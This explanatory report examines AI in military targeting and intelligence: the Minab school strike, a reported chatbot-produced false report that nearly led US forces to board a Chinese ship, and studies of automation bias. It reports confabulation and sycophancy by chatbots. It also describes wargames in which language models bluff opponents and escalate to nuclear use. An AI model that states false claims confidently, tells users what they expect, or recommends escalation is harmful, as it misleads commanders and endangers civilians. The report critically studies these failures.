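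Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very likely right, but that would not show how much the software contributed, because a person can approve a target after seeing only the label "IRGC facility", without checking that the label is correct.

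### How fast software passes on an old error

Outdated records make a target list overstate the danger. A barracks that becomes a school stays on the list as a barracks, whereas a school that becomes a barracks probably isn't listed. In the second case, the military overlooks the barracks but does not bomb anyone by mistake.

A hypothetical example shows how errors build up in a list of military sites. If 1 in 200 sites passes to civilian use each year, a record that nobody has checked for ten years has about a 5% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.049). On a list of 1,000 such sites, about 50 are now civilian. If staff have 250 hours before the war, and a careful check takes half an hour and always finds the error, they can check 500 sites. They would remove about 25 civilian sites and leave about 25 on the list.

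If the same staff use software to nominate 3,000 sites from equally old records, about 150 will be civilian. The staff can still check only 500, so they again remove 25, and 125 remain. The list has tripled, but the number of undetected errors has risen fivefold. The software has not misclassified any buildings, but it has sped up nomination without speeding up checking, so a larger share of the errors in the old records gets through.

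An age warning on each record would not tell the staff which sites to check first, because all the records are equally old. A commander who ignores the warning for any one site has a 95% chance of being right, which may be why officers in a hurry waive such warnings. Over 1,000 sites, ignoring them puts 50 civilian buildings on the strike list.

Whether 95% is good enough depends on how much harm waiting would do. If hitting a school is 1,000 times as bad as leaving a real naval building standing for another day, then by the threshold formula a commander should be 99.9% sure before striking, and an unchecked record falls far short. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the threshold is 91%, and the record would be reliable enough. A commander might defend a low ratio on the first day of a war, when surprise matters and boats and crews may leave a base as soon as the bombing starts. Even then, taking half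 an hour to check a recent image would do very little harm compared with either mistake. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse with pre-planned targets, especially when a government chooses to start the operation.

### Could an automated check have found the school?

Several kinds of automated check could probably have flagged the school, and the simplest needs no AI. If the tool that held the 2019 note had shared its entries with the target database, a search by coordinates would have shown the note beside the record. Shanahan, who also led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

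Targeting experts have also proposed checking sites automatically against public services such as Google Maps. The Minab school would have been fairly easy to find this way, since Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. False alarms are a harder problem, because many bases in towns have a school close by. Flagging every site with a school within 100 metres would include many that are still bases. In Minab the question was which side of a wall the missile would hit. Iran could also list a false school to protect a base, but if a flag only leads to human review, this would just delay the Americans.

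Software could also compare old and new satellite images and flag sites that have changed. The military already had such a tool, but according to Albergotti's experts it was commonly used after a reviewer noticed an anomaly. Reviewers who had only outdated information had little reason to suspect one. Running the check automatically on every target would have made it far more useful.

Suppose it does so on the invented list of 1,000 sites. It flags 90% of the 50 civilian sites and 30% of the other 950, because military bases change over ten years too. Only 45 of the 330 flagged sites, about 14%, are civilian. The staff could check all 330 in 165 of their 250 hours, which would leave five civilian sites on the list instead of 25. With 3,000 sites there would be 990 flags, and the staff would have time to check only about half of them. About 82 civilian sites would stay on the list, which is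 fewer than 125 but still a great many.

Such a check helps only if it draws on evidence independent of the old record, such as a current image or the school's own website. If ten years of reports all call the place an IRGC facility, a language model's fluent summary of them will too. That summary adds no more confirmation than a second screen showing the same test data did in 1979.

Palantir has reportedly since changed its software to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The change seems worthwhile, but nobody outside has tested it, and CNN's sources say commanders set aside the warnings they already had. The Pentagon could instead bar any flagged fixed site from the strike list until a named person has looked at a recent image. Commanders could then no longer waive the warning to save time, and would have to find more reviewers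 or strike fewer targets on the first day.

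## AI-produced intelligence and advice: a false report about a Chinese ship, and simulated crises

The record that led to the strike in Minab was out of date, but it had probably been correct once. Generative AI can also produce claims that were never correct, in fluent prose that looks like an analyst's work. In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, armed Americans reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of such a claim. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military with the claim that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

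### How the false report came about

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling of CNN's account. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at a special operations command gave this material to a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out.

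Military officials treated the report as regular intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, other officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake. *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, from the Argentine outlet Perfil, reports that they went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. None of the retellings explains why they looked again.

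All of this comes from people CNN did not name, and they did not all confirm the same claims. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the most careful account of who said what.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military moved towards intercepting the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of them, according to Hindustan Times and Perfil; Ynet attributes it to all four |
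| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Which chatbot the analyst used | Unknown, including whether it was commercial or built for the government |
| The ship's name and the date | Not public |
| Who would have given the order to board | Not public |

The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, but says it is unclear whether the analyst used it. The secret material came from government databases, which a public chatbot could not have searched. This suggests an internal tool, although an analyst could have broken the rules and pasted the material into a public one. The two kinds of tool may differ little, as a former senior official told CNN that internal tools were mostly copies of commercial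 products "wearing lipstick".

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* reports that the Pentagon did not answer CNN and that US Central Command did not immediately answer either. An unnamed defence official later told the Daily Beast that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, and that it remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

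Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate the incident along with the strike in Minab. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they also want to know whether there have been other serious, undisclosed failures. Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" but cites public reporting, so it is not a second source for what happened. The many news articles are not independent sources either, since nearly all of them retell CNN's report. Some exaggerate it. The headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war* puts nuclear arms on board, and The Insider's *CNN*, a Russian account, describes the Americans as preparing to strike the ship, although CNN's sources described a plan to board it.

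### Would boarding have started a war?

Nobody can know how close the false report came to starting a war, and the phrase "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. In a fairly close precedent from 1993, US officials insisted that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed it for weeks until the governments agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot.

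The comparison is only partly reassuring. The inspection of the Yinhe took place in port by agreement, but armed men arriving without warning might meet resistance, and a crew member or a marine might die. US forces were also fighting in the region already in 2026. Still, officials in Washington and Beijing would have had to make several more decisions before a bad boarding led to war, just as several more decisions were needed before the false missile warnings of 1980 could lead to a nuclear launch.

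American intelligence made nearly the same mistake about the Yinhe without a chatbot. In September, Chinese social media users accused the US military of blaming AI for its own failings, according to Global Times in *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026). The newspaper recalled the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion and the bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. It has an obvious interest in embarrassing the United States, but the objection is a good one, because an analyst chose to rely on the answer and other people chose to act on it. AI still seems to have made it much quicker to produce a wrong conclusion in a convincing form, and one of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

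### Why chatbots state false things confidently

Confabulation, which most people call hallucination, is false content that a generative AI system presents as fact. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given everything before it. The same process produces true and false sentences, and the false ones read just as smoothly.

Training can make this worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests used to compare models reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then a guess with a 10% chance of being right is better than an admission of ignorance. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers. With a penalty of nine points, a guess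 that is right with probability p earns on average

p − 9 × (1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is more than 90%. This is the alarm threshold again, with a false statement nine times as costly as a missed answer. The proposal would help only if the model can tell roughly how likely it is to be right.

American intelligence agencies already thought in 2024 that generative AI should be treated like a "crazy, drunk friend", according to Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024). CNN's sources said in September that false AI output had got into intelligence before the ship incident, and one thought young analysts were especially likely to trust such tools without checking.

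The chatbot may not have invented anything about the ship. TechRadar says it did, but most accounts say it misidentified the material, which could mean that it misread a real entry. Many pumps, valves and metal alloys have both civilian and nuclear uses, so this would be an easy mistake. A clerk who compared the report with the manifest would notice an invented item, but a misread item would be on the manifest, and it might take an engineer to recognise that this kind of valve is no use in a centrifuge.

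Even a very low error rate produces many errors in a large organisation. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If 1 in 100,000 prompts led to a serious falsehood that the user failed to notice, 20 million prompts would produce 200 of them. The true rate is unknown, and most prompts presumably have nothing to do with the use of force.

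Because nuclear cargo is rare, most alarms about it are likely to be false. A chatbot that wrongly flags 1 harmless ship in 1,000 will flag about ten of every 10,000 harmless ships, and an officer who sees a single well-written report about one of them doesn't see the other questions the chatbot was asked.

### How the error gained authority

The analyst used AI to put the chatbot's answer in the standard format, which made it look like the documents that military decision-makers are used to relying on rather than a chatbot's answer. Officials discovered AI's role only when they looked closely, so the report probably did not make it plain. The mixture of sources may also have made the report more convincing. Readers are likely to take a conclusion more seriously if they learn that it draws on secret intercepts, even if the intercepts concerned only the ship's route and the claim about the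 cargo came from the chatbot. It is unknown whether the report left unclear which claims came from which source.

Repetition can also make a report seem more credible than the evidence justifies. Suppose 1 suspicious ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and a report of such cargo is 50 times as likely if the cargo is there as if it is not. One report raises the probability from 0.1% to about 5%. A second, independent report of the same quality raises it to about 71%, and a third to about 99%. But if the second and third reports were based only on the first, the probability is still about 5%. An officer who treats all three as independent will be almost certain of something that is very probably false.

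Generative AI makes this easier in at least two ways. Rewording takes little effort, so three reports with the same origin may not have a sentence in common. And two analysts who separately ask different chatbots may get the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, with only a few wrong answers to choose from, so the figure would probably be lower for free text. It is still a reason to distrust agreement between chatbots, as one would distrust agreement between two radars running the same software.

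A chatbot may also agree with whatever its user seems to expect. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this tendency in all five AI assistants they tested. They traced part of it to training on human ratings, since people sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one. A user who asks "Which of these items could Iran use in a nuclear weapons program?" rather than "What is this cargo?" suggests to the chatbot that there is something to find.

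Only some of this applies to the ship report. CNN's sources describe a wrong identification, a second use of AI to format the report, wide circulation, and officers who took the result for ordinary intelligence. They do not describe a second report that seemed to confirm the first, and one report was apparently enough. What the analyst asked or expected is not public.

### Where a check would have been cheap

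People were involved at every step. The analyst read the chatbot's answer, officials read the report, and planners prepared the boarding. Any of them could have asked what evidence supported the claim about the cargo. TechRadar notes that nobody has said which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the planners. According to CNN's sources, different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying what they produce.

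The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers only 30 nautical miles in two hours, so a two-hour check would rarely have let it escape, unless it was about to reach port. Aircraft could have followed it in the meantime. By the threshold formula, the check should have come first, because waiting would have done almost no harm and a mistaken boarding could have done great harm. Officials did eventually check and caught the error, but one success does not show how often such checks work, and errors that nobody caught would be less likely to become public as AI errors.

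The senators want "strong tradecraft standards" to keep AI errors out of every report that analysts distribute. No standard will achieve that, but a modest rule would help a good deal: reports could link each factual claim to its source and mark any claim that only a model had made. The link has to lead to the original document, because a model can invent citations as easily as it can invent details of a ship's cargo. With such a link, a planner could have opened the ship's manifest.

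### Misjudging a threat and preferring to escalate

As far as anyone has reported, the chatbot in this incident gave a wrong answer about cargo but did not recommend boarding. Researchers have run a series of experiments on a different question: how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them in a crisis. News coverage tends to conflate the incident with these experiments.

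The threshold formula distinguishes misperceiving a threat from preferring escalation. Whether to use force depends on p, the estimated probability of danger, and p*, the probability above which one would act. Suppose the true chance that a ship carries nuclear components is 5%. One adviser would board only above 90%, but has been misled into an estimate of 99%. Another correctly estimates 5%, but would board at anything above 1%. Both recommend boarding. Better evidence could correct the first adviser's misperception, but it would not change the second's advice, which comes from a preference for escalation. Making the chatbot more cautious about recommending force would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship.

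Most of the simulations present the model with an event, such as an invasion or a blockade, as fact and record its response. They therefore provide much more evidence about p* than about p.

### The first simulations

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). In its simulated games, eight invented countries interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day, and the same language model played all eight countries within a game. On each turn, a country chose from 27 actions that ranged from waiting and negotiating through sanctions and military exercises to invasion and nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. Each game began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyber attack. Five models played each of these scenarios ten times, for a total of 150 games.

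All five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base) escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and they tended to build up arms even when the game began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." Using such a model as an adviser would not be sensible, so its results are better read as evidence of what that training does.

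The study's main measure gave each action a score, with 4 points for posturing, such as a military exercise, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. Fifteen exercises therefore count as much as one nuclear attack. A rising score shows that a game is getting tenser, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to using a nuclear weapon.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with people playing the same game, which Rivera and colleagues did not do. They gave 214 national security experts, in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate the same teams. People and models agreed on a good deal overall, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from people on particular actions. The results depended on the model, the strategic instructions, and whether the model chose directly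 or first wrote out a discussion between the players. Those discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Telling a model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, also made no significant difference. This is a serious problem for using such simulations to predict what a particular leader will do.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Those models were obsolete by 2026, when Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much stronger ones in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states against each other in 21 games. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and separately chose an action, so it could bluff.

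In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller one intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks on the other country were rare but did occur. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, a model reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. Payne found little sign of the nuclear taboo, the strong reluctance to use any nuclear weapon that many scholars think has restrained leaders since 1945.

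The models reasoned at length about their opponents' beliefs and tried to deceive them. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end, and tended to lose them. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply as the deadline approached. One rule of the game can therefore make the same model look restrained or aggressive. Real leaders seldom face a known deadline after which nothing counts.

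If the 21 games were independent, the 95% figure is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to almost 100%. This uncertainty matters less than the design, because more games under the same rules would make the figure more precise but no more relevant to a real crisis.

Payne did not run the same games with people, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the scenarios. An indirect comparison suggests that the models were unusually willing to use nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied records of American Cold War crisis games and found that the officials and experts who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But those games had different rules and stakes, and some players may have acted the way they wanted their colleagues to see them act.

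### How much the rules and prompts decide

Other results show that the tendency to escalate can be changed. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used the design of an earlier wargame study and added two simple, non-technical interventions that any user could make. Escalation fell substantially throughout the game. They conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because if one user can make a model more cautious with a small change, another can presumably make it more aggressive just as easily, perhaps without noticing.

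Models also differ in how readily they recommend escalation. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 short foreign-policy scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended less escalation than Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model. The models also often gave less escalatory advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain, so an American president and a Chinese one who asked the same chatbot about the same crisis might get different advice. This comparison between countries is one of the clearer measurements of preference, because only the country's name changes.

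It is hard to say how fictional stakes affect these results, because nobody can start a real crisis for comparison. A model that treats the exercise as a game may play to win, as many people do in a board game about war, and its training text contains a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which crises get worse. It might then be more careful when the stakes were real. But it might also fail to recognise real stakes, because a real crisis would reach it as text too.

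Present military use is also closer to advising a leader than to playing one. In Payne's games, the model's choice took effect at once, whereas a commander who asks a model for three options can reject all of them. The games did not test how often people reject a machine's advice. Companies have released newer models since Payne's games, so his rates describe only the three older models he tested. Lamparth's comparison of models with people is even older.

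### Where the games do test perception

Payne's design comes closest to testing misjudgement as well as preference. Each model had to forecast its opponent's next move, so researchers can compare the forecast with what the opponent did. His rules also included accidents, in which an action turned out more violent than the model had chosen. The opponent then had to respond to an attack that nobody had intended, much as a Baltic government has to respond to a drone that nobody aimed at it. The record of moves alone doesn't show whether the opponent escalated because it mistook the accident for a deliberate attack, which would be a misperception, or would have escalated anyway, which would be a preference.

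An experiment on the ship problem could fairly cheaply distinguish errors in judging evidence from a bias towards escalation. Researchers would first give a model several hundred manifests whose contents they already knew, a few of them listing real nuclear components, and ask only how likely such components were. They would count the overestimates and underestimates, and check whether a leading question increased them. In a second test, they would tell the model that the chance was 5%, 50% or 95% and ask what the navy should do. A model that recommended boarding at 5% would be biased towards escalation, even if it assessed manifests accurately. A model that recommended boarding only at 95% would pass this test for aggression, but it would still produce the report that sent armed men towards a Chinese ship if it put the chance of nuclear components in a shipment of farm pumps at 99%.

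## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's errors

Experimenters can measure how often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes by planting the mistakes. A single case, like the false report about the Chinese ship, can't show how often this happens.

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as the Patriot crew did when their screen labelled a friendly jet a missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, such as when an analyst doesn't look for a hospital because the software shows none. Algorithm aversion means relying on a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues give the crew of the Vincennes as an example, although Aegis had not identified the airliner.

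A single mistake does not prove either bias. If a program is right 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time, the person is better off following the program, even though this will sometimes mean giving up a correct answer. An experiment has to compare how much people rely on the machine with how much they should.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They first did five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback.

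Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see some of the features only partly or not at all. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. In some rounds they got no advice and could not change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through them, and whether its advice was right.

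Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The tested human analyst persuaded them most often. Of the two untested advisers, they were more likely to follow the AI, which suggests that people expect more of an untested machine than of an untested human.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a little background in AI changed their answers after AI advice more often than people with the least or the most. They measured background with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their model, people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for people at the top of the scale. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

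This curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. It includes every change of answer, even changes from wrong to right. Few people were near the top of the scale (only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly), so the 16% is mostly an extrapolation from people who knew less. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than the 50% expected from chance. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to defer to an adviser described as extensively tested.

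A less prominent result is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among participants who had done badly in practice, around 50% of the changes they made on the AI's advice were improvements if they had little AI background, and nearly 70% if they had a lot. Those with more background were better at choosing when to follow the advice.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

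| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and the 8.3% describe nearly the same behaviour with different denominators. The 516 rounds behind the 3.9% seem to include those where the AI's advice was right, about half the total, in which cadets had no wrong advice to follow. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by the roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice gives 7.8%, close to the 8.3% from the statistical model. For the public, 143 errors in about 796 such rounds is 18.0%. The model used 870 rounds with wrong advice from both groups and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores,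 AI background and trust in AI.

The 8.3% figure is more useful to someone worried about a faulty targeting program, because it estimates how often wrong advice misleads people. It is probably too low for cadets who started with the right answer, because rounds in which a cadet's first answer was wrong and matched the AI's wrong advice did not count as errors. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, they began with the right answer in about 199 of the 258 rounds and switched after the AI's wrong advice in 20 of those, or 10%.

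The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call these rounds "algorithm aversion" and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But their count includes rounds in which a participant had already given the right answer, the AI agreed, and the participant kept it. On the same 77% assumption, about 199 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" were of this kind, which leaves about 30 rounds in which a cadet refused a correction, compared with 20 in which a cadet accepted a false correction. This estimate is rough, because the test rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not, but on these numbers aversion was not many times as common as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

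The advice was also right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. A cadet who ignored it completely would have done as well as one who used it, but would have scored very high for aversion. The participants could not know this, since half of them at any time were reading that the adviser had passed extensive tests. But a real program that was right half the time would not stay in service for long, and people may behave differently with a good one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets' 8.3% could therefore be too low for a system that is nearly always right.

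### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, though they say they can't prove it. The model's 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but training is only one of several other possible explanations.

West Point selects its students rather than admitting them at random, so the cadets may have differed from the public before they enrolled. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, for a bonus of 0.1% of the points in a course, and these volunteers may have been more conscientious than the rest. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public had also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that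 the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person has learned little about AI since. That may be true of the task, but the two groups' attitudes to AI did differ. Among the public, the share who thought AI was more accurate than humans exceeded the share who disagreed by about 27 percentage points, while among the cadets the share who disagreed was larger by about 7 points. Three more years of chatbot errors, rather than a West Point education, could have produced some of the cadets' scepticism.

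The statistical model also gives little support to the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets from following wrong advice. They had much more AI background than the public, but once the model accounted for group, AI background did not predict who followed that advice. Practice scores did not predict it either, although five rounds measure skill poorly. General military training, care over the task, or a habit of trusting their own first answer may have protected the cadets.

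Mistakes in the survey had no consequences. Real stakes might make officers more careful, or hurry and fear might make them rely more on the machine. The test also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so the test could not show whether they became less vigilant when the machine gave none. An experiment could test this by having software mark all but one of the enemy aircraft in a crowded picture and counting how many people notice the unmarked one.

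To learn whether training works, West Point could randomly choose which cadets take a course on AI errors this year and which take it next year, then test both groups after the first course ends and before the second begins. This would remove most of the differences in age, country, selection and date between the trained and untrained groups.

### More realistic decisions

A larger study of military personnel points away from automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing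 to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision aid, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result seems to conflict with the 20-second checks that +972 Magazine's sources described in Gaza, but both could be true. Those officers were reportedly under pressure to find more targets, whereas participants in an experiment have no quota and no superior waiting for results. People may also be wary of a machine in their first few decisions and stop checking its output after several hundred.

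Willingness to approve also differs from the ability to spot errors. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 strikes, 100 of them on civilians, and officers approve half of each kind, including 50 of the mistaken strikes. If better explanations raise approval to 60% of each kind, the officers are less averse to the program, but they approve ten more mistaken strikes. Explanations help only if officers approve fewer mistaken strikes, or at least if approvals of correct strikes rise much more than approvals of mistaken ones. According to the abstract, the explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". This is encouraging, but testing whether people catch errors would require recommendations that the researchers knew to be wrong.

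An Australian project did include wrong labels. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had trainee officers act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 short clips of a person approaching with a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. A text label on the video was correct, wrong or absent. The first 54 participants saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers thought the picture might have been too easy to read, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 participants, but the labels still made no significant difference.

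With so few people, the experiment could have missed quite a large effect. In one set of blurred clips, the model's estimate of correct decisions was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even that gap could have been due to chance. The result is also odd because a wrong label should not help.

The trainees' own errors were much larger than any effect of the labels. In clear footage of a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if they held an unusually shaped camera. About two-thirds of trainees would therefore have shot the person with the camera. A correct label should prevent this mistake, but correct labels did not measurably improve decisions overall. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that both the fears and the hopes about such labels may be premature, at least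 when soldiers feel sure of what they see.

Evidence from more senior officers is mostly about their opinions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. The survey doesn't show whether they would catch an error, because an officer with sensible views about when to trust AI can still miss a wrong label.

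### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Judging before seeing the advice.** Both aircraft experiments made people give their own answer before seeing the machine's. They could then compare the two, and a disagreement gave them a reason to look again. But every participant did this, so the experiments can't show how much it helped. Many real displays show the machine's label together with the image, and people could follow wrong advice more often there. Answering first also takes time, and it doesn't help when a person can't form an opinion without the machine, as with a score based on millions of phone records.

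**Independent verification** has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and check it for themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A button that opens the original image would therefore probably help users catch errors more than a paragraph on why the program chose its label.

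**Displayed uncertainty.** The closest evidence comes from describing the adviser to participants as either tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser, while the description made hardly any difference to the comparable public. Trained users may make better use of information about reliability, but the cadets gained nothing from it here because the researchers had set both advisers' accuracy at random, regardless of the description. A display showing "95% confident" will likewise mislead the most attentive users if nobody has checked the figure against real results.

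**Practice with faulty systems.** An article in the legal journal Justice proposes simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally. This is plausible, since Lyell and Coiera found that people who had seen the automation's accuracy vary made fewer errors with it. But people also lose trust in a system after seeing it fail, so if a program errs once in 100 cases and the simulator makes it err once in three, commanders may learn to ignore it. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling commanders the real error rate and showing them which kinds of case the program gets wrong.

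### When approval is more than a formality

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, but may be unable to judge it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, list several reasons: the person may not understand the system, be unable to monitor every step, be too slow, or defer to the machine out of automation bias. They propose relying more on trained judgement and character, which they treat as a limited resource that commanders should not exhaust. Their argument is philosophical and they do not test it, but the experiments and the earlier cases suggest four things a reviewer needs.

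Reviewers need enough time for each check. If software proposes targets faster than people can check them, as in the earlier example of the outdated target list, even careful reviewers will have to leave some unchecked. More reviewers would help with fixed sites, but not when the deadline is a missile's flight time. In that case, most of the checking has to happen earlier, when people set the classification rules.

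Independent information matters just as much. In an example from Wood and Rebera, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a reviewer sees on video that the person has no weapon. The review works because the video shows whether the person is armed. A video of a man flagged as a member of an armed group would reveal very little, because membership is not visible. Petrov in 1983 could at least weigh the alarm against his knowledge that the system was new and unreliable.

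Reviewers may also see too little to notice that something is missing. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts ordinary automation bias with the "triage trap". In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. In the triage trap, the software narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice. If a program sorts 3,000 possible targets and displays 50, even a perfect review of the 50 can't find an error among the other 2,950. Somebody has to examine a random sample of what the software left out, which is the most direct way to find errors of omission.

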